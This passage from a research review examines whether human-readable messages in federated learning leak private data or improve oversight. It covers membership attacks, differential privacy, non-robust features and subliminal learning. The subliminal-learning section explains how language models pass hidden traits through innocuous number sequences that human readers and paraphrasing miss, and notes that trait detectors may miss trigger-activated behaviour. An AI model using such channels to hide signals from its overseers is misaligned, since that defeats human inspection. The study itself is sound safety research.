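| Trajectory matching | Images from elsewhere | 80.42% | 0.18% |
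| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | – | 83.26% | 0.40% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | – | 90.36% | 9.31% |
| No protection | – | 94.78% | 100.00% |

Almost all the leakage came from the starting images. With distribution matching, the attack found 89% of the test images that the client had used as starting points, but only 0.16% of the others. This is a problem for FedDM, which starts from real photographs. FedVCK starts from random noise, which looks much safer, although noise lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in this test.

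The trajectory matching result matters most for readable messages. When trajectory matching started from private images, the attack found only 7% of the test images used as starting points, yet the synthetic images looked almost identical to the originals. The attack had access only to the final model, whereas a federated server would have the synthetic images themselves. FedDM's uploads have an SSIM of 0.96 to real CIFAR-10 images before any attack, which makes them closer to the originals than the best reconstructions in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*.

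*Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has the synthetic dataset. Depending on the method and the number of images, they report finding between 3% and 78% of members at the same 0.1% false-alarm rate. They used 100 to 1,000 synthetic images per class, far more than a FedDM client sends. Their attack also learned from a second image collection, and if the non-members came from that collection, the attack may partly have been telling the two collections apart. They also claim to recover training samples, but they count an image as recovered if a classifier assigns it to the intended class, so a recovered image needn't resemble any particular real one.

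Carlini and colleagues were right that condensation doesn't provide privacy without drawbacks. Starting from outside images seems to prevent most of the leakage that researchers have measured through the final model. But it lowers accuracy somewhat and doesn't guarantee privacy, and in Zhao and Zhang's tests, DP-SGD was more accurate and leaked nearly as little.

### Predictions and text

Predictions can leak private data even when the examples are harmless. Zhao and Zhang trained a model on private images, then used its predictions on synthetic pictures to train a second model that never saw the private data. The second model reached 92% accuracy, but an attack still found 43% of the mislabelled images. One synthetic picture had a structural similarity (SSIM) of only 0.17 with a private image, so a participant looking at it would have had no reason to worry, yet the first model gave the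 two almost the same prediction scores.

The first model passed on its full scores. FedCT's clients send only the chosen class, which contains much less information. This should reduce the leak but may not remove it, since Dong and colleagues cite earlier membership attacks that succeeded using only the chosen classes. Suppose a clinic's decision tree has a branch that contains only Ada. If a public example falls into the same branch, the clinic's vote on it reveals her outcome.

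Unlike a gradient, text may leak private data without an attack. If a FedCoFiT client's model has memorised a patient's name and repeats it in an answer, the server can read it. A lesson or a revised prompt could repeat such a detail too. The client can at least search its answers for names and phone numbers before sending them, which it can't do with a gradient. But a search would miss a rare combination of symptoms that identifies someone.

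Keeping the text on the client and sending internal numbers doesn't necessarily protect it. In split learning, the client runs the first and last layers of a language model and the server runs the rest. Miao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Mirage*, explain that the correct answers in this training are the next words of the private text. A server can therefore search for the words that best explain the gradients the client returns. These gradients also keep the examples in a batch separate, which makes the search easier than with an ordinary update.

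### What noise protects and what it costs

Differential privacy can protect readable messages if the client adds noise to its statistics before making a message from them. A picture drawn using only the noisy values has the same privacy guarantee as those values. Adding noise only to the search for a representative isn't enough, because the search starts from the exact average.

However, the noise may hide the picture. In an average of 64 handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels between 0 (black) and 1 (white), replacing one digit can change every pixel of the average by up to 1/64. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a $\delta$ of 0.00001, the usual formula for normally distributed noise gives a standard deviation of about 2.1 per pixel, which would make the image unrecognizable. With 6,400 digits, it would be 0.02, which is hardly visible. About 32 clients like Fan and colleagues', with 200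 images each, could provide that many if all their images showed the same digit and they added their totals through secure aggregation.

That calculation covers one message. Vargas Guerrero and colleagues stress that each further round reveals more, because an attacker can compare successive messages. A system that sends new pictures each round must add more noise or accept a weaker overall privacy guarantee, so sending well-protected pictures in a single round may use the privacy budget better.

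How much accuracy falls depends heavily on how strong the guarantee has to be. In Zhao and Zhang's tests on CIFAR-10, DP-SGD lowered accuracy from 95% to 83% while keeping the attack's success close to that of random guessing. For a formal guarantee with an $\varepsilon$ of 2, Carlini and colleagues list accuracies of only 64–66%, when the best models without privacy protection exceeded 96%. Those results date from 2020 and 2022, and large deployments can do much better, as Gboard's models show, because each person is a tiny part of the total.

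For text, Shrikanth and colleagues found that every level of noise they tried reduced exact recovery from 78% to zero, while limiting the size of the gradients made no difference. They don't report how the noise affected the model's accuracy, so it's unclear whether a model protected this way would still be accurate enough to use. The result also applies only to their attack and is not a formal guarantee.

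Legibility and privacy therefore conflict most when a message has to describe a few people in detail, as with two patients at one clinic or a synthetic photograph that began as a real one. Noise strong enough to protect them would also remove the details the reader wanted. The conflict is much smaller for counts, averages and common patterns from thousands of people, where the same guarantee needs little noise. A small clinic that wants to send readable records has too few patients to protect them this way, and they are about as exposed as if it sent unprotected single-step gradients.

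## Whether legible messages improve human oversight

A clinic might accept that exposure if readable records helped somebody catch mistakes. For that, the readable part of a message has to contain what the model learns, and readers have to make better decisions with it than without it. The clinic with the tenfold visit counts meets the first condition, because the model trains on the same 30 visits that the nurse sees, but other faults may not be visible to her.

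### Changes too small to notice

A person looking at a photograph notices shapes and large patches of colour. A network adds up contributions from every pixel, so many tiny changes can have a large combined effect.

Suppose a logistic unit like the clinic's takes the 784 pixels of a digit as inputs, each between 0 and 1. Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the unit gives a certain image a probability of 0.5. Raising each pixel with a positive weight by 0.05 and lowering the others by 0.05, ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, increases the unit's total by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92 and the probability to 0.98. If the image's label is 1, the model's error shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.0195, so the bias gradient becomes about 26 times smaller. Most viewers would see the same digit with faint speckle.

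Clients use this kind of freedom when they search for a representative near the average image. Fan and colleagues compare the search to adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered slightly to mislead it. A viewer sees mostly the average, but the small changes determine how well the gradient matches. The disturbances in the CNN's representatives were at least visible, though a viewer couldn't tell how they affected the model.

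Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether a network can learn a task from such changes alone:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on photographs.
2. They picked a new class for each training photograph, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. They altered the pixels slightly until the classifier saw the new class. The altered picture was nearly indistinguishable from the original.
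4. They gave the picture the new label, so a person would see a dog labelled "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures only and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table shows the new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
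|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same new class for all pictures of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When the new classes were random, the visible content of a picture was almost no help in predicting its label, yet the network classified well over half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a later comment, Goh pointed out that a little visible information may still have leaked into the labels.

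The accuracy in the last row is lower but more convincing. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call every dog in the test a cat, so it should get nearly everything wrong. The trained network got 43.7% right. An operator who checked these training pictures by eye would conclude that every label was wrong and badly misjudge what the model was learning from them.

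Ilyas and colleagues call the patterns behind this result non-robust features. For a task with two classes, written as $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to agree with the class:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst small change $\delta$ that somebody could make to the image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

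A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Training rewards a network for using any feature that meets the first, whether or not people can see it.

Another of their experiments is closer to dataset condensation. They adjusted one photograph until a late layer of a network responded to it as it did to a second, unrelated photograph. With an ordinary network, the result still looked more like the first photograph. Networks trained on such pictures, each given the label of its second photograph, still classified ordinary photographs well. When they made the adjustments with a network trained to resist small changes to its input, the pictures resembled the second photograph in content.

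This suggests a remedy for representatives and condensed images. If the global model resisted small changes to its inputs, a client would have to make visible changes to match a gradient. Fan and colleagues used ordinary training, so their results don't show whether this would work. Making the model resistant might also lower its accuracy, because it could no longer use signals that are useful but fragile.

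The comparison has limits. Ilyas and colleagues altered their pictures to fool a finished classifier, while a representative imitates the gradient of a model that is still learning. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some small changes exploit quirks of one model without adding or removing any feature of the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are tied to recognisable patterns and may be easier to interpret than they seem. The 2019 results show that a readable picture can carry a strong hidden signal, but not how strong that signal is in a representative.

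Researchers could measure that fairly easily by training one model on representatives and another on the plain averages, which lack the small changes. They could also blur the representatives, or round their pixel values, before training. If accuracy barely fell, the model would be learning mostly from the visible part. FedDM offers slight evidence for this, since unaltered photographs trained its model almost as well as condensed ones.

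Unaltered photographs also contain non-robust features, so an engineer with full access to the raw data would still miss some of what a model learns from it. It would therefore be unfair to reject readable messages for having the same weakness as the raw data they replace.

### Traits hidden in readable text

Text can also carry hidden signals. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a language model with some trait generates text unrelated to that trait, such as sequences of numbers, and a second model picks up the trait by training on the text. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), this happens even after researchers filter the text for correct format.

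*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises an explanation by Schrodi and colleagues. Suppose one teacher prefers cats and another prefers dogs, and both continue the sequence "87, 56, 12". They would choose the same next number at almost every position, but at a few positions the first might choose 41 and the second 43. A student that trains on the first teacher's numbers learns to choose 41 there. If the student started as a copy of the same model as the teacher, the weight changes that make it choose 41 also tend to make it prefer cats. Schrodi and colleagues found that leaving these rare positions out of the training mostly stopped the preference from transferring.

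A person reading the numbers would have no reason to find 41 more suspicious than 43. Rewriting the text may not help either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Gisler and colleagues in which traits were still passed on after the text was faithfully paraphrased, and even when its content contradicted them.

Clients in federated learning normally start each round from the same model, as in the experiments where researchers first saw this effect. *Distributed Subliminal Learning* (Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) uses the effect to share knowledge deliberately. In one experiment, three participants trained copies of a language model to name the cat, pasta and the maple as their favourite animal, food and tree. Each participant then had its model continue random number sequences and sent 40,000 of the results to the server, which trained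 a fresh copy of the original model on all of them.

The new model had picked up all three preferences. On average, the share of its answers containing the favourite word was 94.6 percentage points higher than the original model's, compared with 97.5 points higher for the participants' own models. A person reading all 120,000 messages would have found no mention of cats, pasta or maples.

The same method passed on some skill at mathematics. Ten participants each trained a smaller model on school mathematics problems and sent only number sequences. The server's model then answered 32.2% of new problems correctly, up from 10.2% for the original model, while the participants' models averaged 58.9%. If the scoring rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, some of this gain may have come from learning the expected format.

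Fenoglio and colleagues also ran ordinary federated training over many rounds, with 20 clients that sent their models' scores for each class on random noise. The global model reached 96.8% accuracy on MNIST, half a point below FedAvg, but was about ten points below it on CIFAR-10. These experiments are weaker evidence about readable messages, because a person would learn little from those scores.

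The claim that hidden traits would spread by accident in a system that sends sensible text is still an inference. FedCoFiT meets the main conditions for this, because its clients train their models on each other's answers. But the answers the server keeps may come from many clients, which could dilute any single client's influence. The inference is weaker for FedTextGrad and Federation over Text, because their models follow shared text as instructions and don't change their weights. The experiments on subliminal learning, in contrast, train the student on the text.

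Researchers disagree about how much shared starting weights matter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that traits transfer only if teacher and student begin with the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights and, in one model family, even different pretraining text. If the second result holds up, letting clients use different models, as FedCoFiT does, would not reliably block hidden traits.

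Programs may be better than people at finding such traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes how to identify a trait from the student's adapter without looking at the text the student trained on. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that needs no prior knowledge of the trait. The method assumes the trait shows up consistently across tasks, so it may miss behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. The experiments covered only one language model.

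An operator with the right software could learn more about a hidden trait from the parameter update than from the text, contrary to the usual argument for readable messages. A dishonest client could also exploit the difference between what people read in a message and what a model learns from it.

### What the proposals measured

Most faults are probably more ordinary than a hidden preference for cats. The readable part of a message may well contain a wrong unit or a bad label, but people might not notice it.

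The main proposals offer little evidence on whether legible messages improve human oversight. Fan and colleagues write that having one point per batch "significantly aids human oversight", but they measured accuracy and how smoothly training converged, not oversight. Zhao and colleagues measured FedPix's accuracy, speed and image similarity, but not how well anyone could audit the uploads.

Accuracy and image similarity measures cannot replace a test with people. Networks trained on pictures that seemed wrongly labelled were still fairly accurate, and the thumbnails that users could most easily compare with the originals got the worst similarity scores.

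Augenstein and colleagues came closer to a test of oversight with their planted faults, but they knew what they were looking for.

### Three inspection tools and their users

The closest human evidence comes from studies in which people used tools for inspecting federated systems, but none of these studies tested representatives or condensed images.

*HetVis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for comparing one client's data with other clients' data. Because an analyst at one client can't see the others' data, HetVis compares models instead. It trains a separate model on the client's own data, finds records on which this model and the global model disagree, and shows them to the analyst in groups of similar records.

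In one case study, the developers examined a model that detects face masks. At round 90, the two models gave different predictions for 547 records. One group contained seven pictures of a person holding a banana over their mouth, all wrongly labelled as wearing a mask. The global model's predictions contradicted those labels, but by round 200 it classified at least one of them as showing a mask. Wang and colleagues concluded that they should correct the labels and warn the other client.

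In this example, the developers found a real labelling fault that nobody seems to have planted. They could do so because they were looking at the client's own photographs and used the global model to decide where to look. The comparison needs only local data and the global model, so it should also work with secure aggregation. The example is therefore better evidence for explaining models than for sending readable messages.

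Wang and colleagues then interviewed three researchers who had worked on federated learning for two years. In a session of about an hour, each saw a demonstration and freely explored the cases the developers had already studied. All three said HetVis was better than their usual methods at helping them form reasonable hypotheses. They disagreed about which of two views was better for identifying important pixels. Two wanted to inspect single layers of the network, which the developers later made possible.

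The paper also includes a "comparative study" of two ways of grouping records. HetVis put 45 pictures of a printed digit 1 into one group, while the standard method produced no group larger than six. Larger groups probably make a pattern easier to spot, but the study didn't test this with users.

*GraphFederator* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2020) handles networks of people or documents held by several parties. Each client sends summaries that an analyst can partly read, including histograms of attributes, along with numerical descriptions from which the system redraws likely links. These summaries make it the closest of the three tools to a system with legible messages.

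An expert from the game company NetEase used it to look for suspicious trades between players on four game servers. The system flagged 20,526 unusual players. He narrowed these to players the company had already banned, looked at the trades among them and picked out three clusters that matched his experience of cheating. The clusters contained 168 trades, of which 113 were truly anomalous.

Han and colleagues report a detection rate of 67.26% for the expert, compared with 50.90% for the automatic method. But the 67.26% is the share of his selections that were right (113 of 168). It doesn't show how many anomalous trades he missed, and he could have raised it by picking only the most obvious cluster. Some of the improvement may also come from filtering for banned players, which a program could do without him. With one expert and no comparison group, it's impossible to separate the tool's contribution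 from his own knowledge.

Han and colleagues interviewed five more NetEase experts after a demonstration of about ten minutes, and all five said the tool could help them analyse players without touching the raw data. But two of the researchers also work at NetEase, and ten minutes is hardly enough to find out where a tool misleads its users. A professor who tried it on citation data was more critical and wanted analysts to control the privacy settings, because otherwise they would miss interesting patterns.

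*VFLens* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for vertical federated learning, in which parties hold different facts about the same people. For example, a bank might have records of its customers' incomes and a shop records of their purchases. The tool helps the bank choose which facts and which customers to use for training. The bank's staff see the shop's facts only as anonymous codes with importance scores, so they can't judge whether the facts make sense.

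The experiment used public data on credit-card defaults. With all 50 facts and 10,000 customers, training took more than a day and the model was 82% accurate. After someone used VFLens to choose 34 facts and 2,100 customers, training took two hours and accuracy was 79%. This would be a useful saving, but the experiment had no comparison with 2,100 customers chosen at random, so it can't show that human judgement helped.

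Tian and colleagues interviewed five practitioners at a finance and AI organisation: a project manager, a researcher, two engineers and a business contact. The interviewees liked the design and found it easy to learn, but they had earlier told the developers what they needed, so they were likely to find the result useful.

Interviews like these can reveal confusing displays and missing functions, and show whether specialists would want a tool at all. They are much weaker evidence that a tool works. Even if the three HetVis interviewees had been a random sample of researchers, their unanimous approval would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with only about 37% of all such researchers agreeing. An expert can also like a tool that leads to worse decisions, and only a comparison with known faults would reveal this.

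### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would plant known faults in simulated federated systems and ask operators to find them. Each operator would work with four kinds of information:

- plain parameter updates
- updates with the best available explanation tools
- legible messages, such as representatives or condensed images
- samples and counts that describe all clients together

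The systems should contain several types of fault. One clinic could record ten times too many visits, another could mix up two labels, and a group of phones could swap black and white. At least one fault should be invisible in the message, like the preference for cats. Some systems should have no fault but include an honest client with unusual data, such as a geriatric clinic or a region where every parked car has snow on it. Without such clients, an operator could do well by reporting anything that looks different.

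The researchers would record how many faults operators found, how often they raised false alarms and how long they took. False alarms matter a lot when faults are rare. Suppose one clinic in 100 has a fault, and operators catch 90% of faulty clinics but also flag 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 clinics, they would flag nine faulty ones and about 50 sound ones. Only about 15% of their reports would be right, and clinic staff might soon stop answering them.

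Oversight also involves more than finding the fault. Operators should identify the client and the cause where the information allows it, then choose a correction. The researchers could retrain the model with that correction and see whether it improves.

The experiment could be modest in size. For example, 48 operators could each examine 16 systems, four with each kind of information, with faults in half of the systems. That would give 96 attempts to find a fault with each kind of information. If the attempts were independent, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70%. Attempts by the same person aren't fully independent, so the researchers might need more operators, and they would certainly need more to compare results for each type of fault. At ten minutes per system, each operator would work for a little under three hours.

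Every operator should face the same types of fault in a random order, and none should see the same system twice. The people running the sessions shouldn't know where the faults are. Operators would also need practice with every format, or the results would mostly reflect what they already knew.

Two further comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. Some operators could work from the raw records, which would show how many faults people can find with full access. A program could search the same updates and messages for unusual values. If it found as many faults as the operators did, with no more false alarms, making messages readable would have to be justified by what people add afterwards, such as working out the cause.

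The comparison should also keep privacy and accuracy as equal as possible. Representatives that reveal nearly every patient might help operators simply because they reveal more, so the fairest comparison would be with an explanation tool that has access to an equally revealing update.

Fan and colleagues' claim would gain strong support if operators with legible messages found more of the visible faults than those with explained updates, without raising more false alarms. If the operators with legible messages missed the hidden fault and felt more confident that the system was sound, that would be a warning that legible messages can create false confidence. To check for this, the researchers should ask for a confidence rating with every answer.

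Participants deciding whether to send a message need a different test, because they are judging privacy. Researchers could show people their own photographs next to the uploads made from them and ask which uploads they would send. They could then run a reconstruction attack on the uploads and show people the results. If people regularly approved uploads from which the attack could restore a recognisable face, inspecting the uploads would have given them false reassurance.
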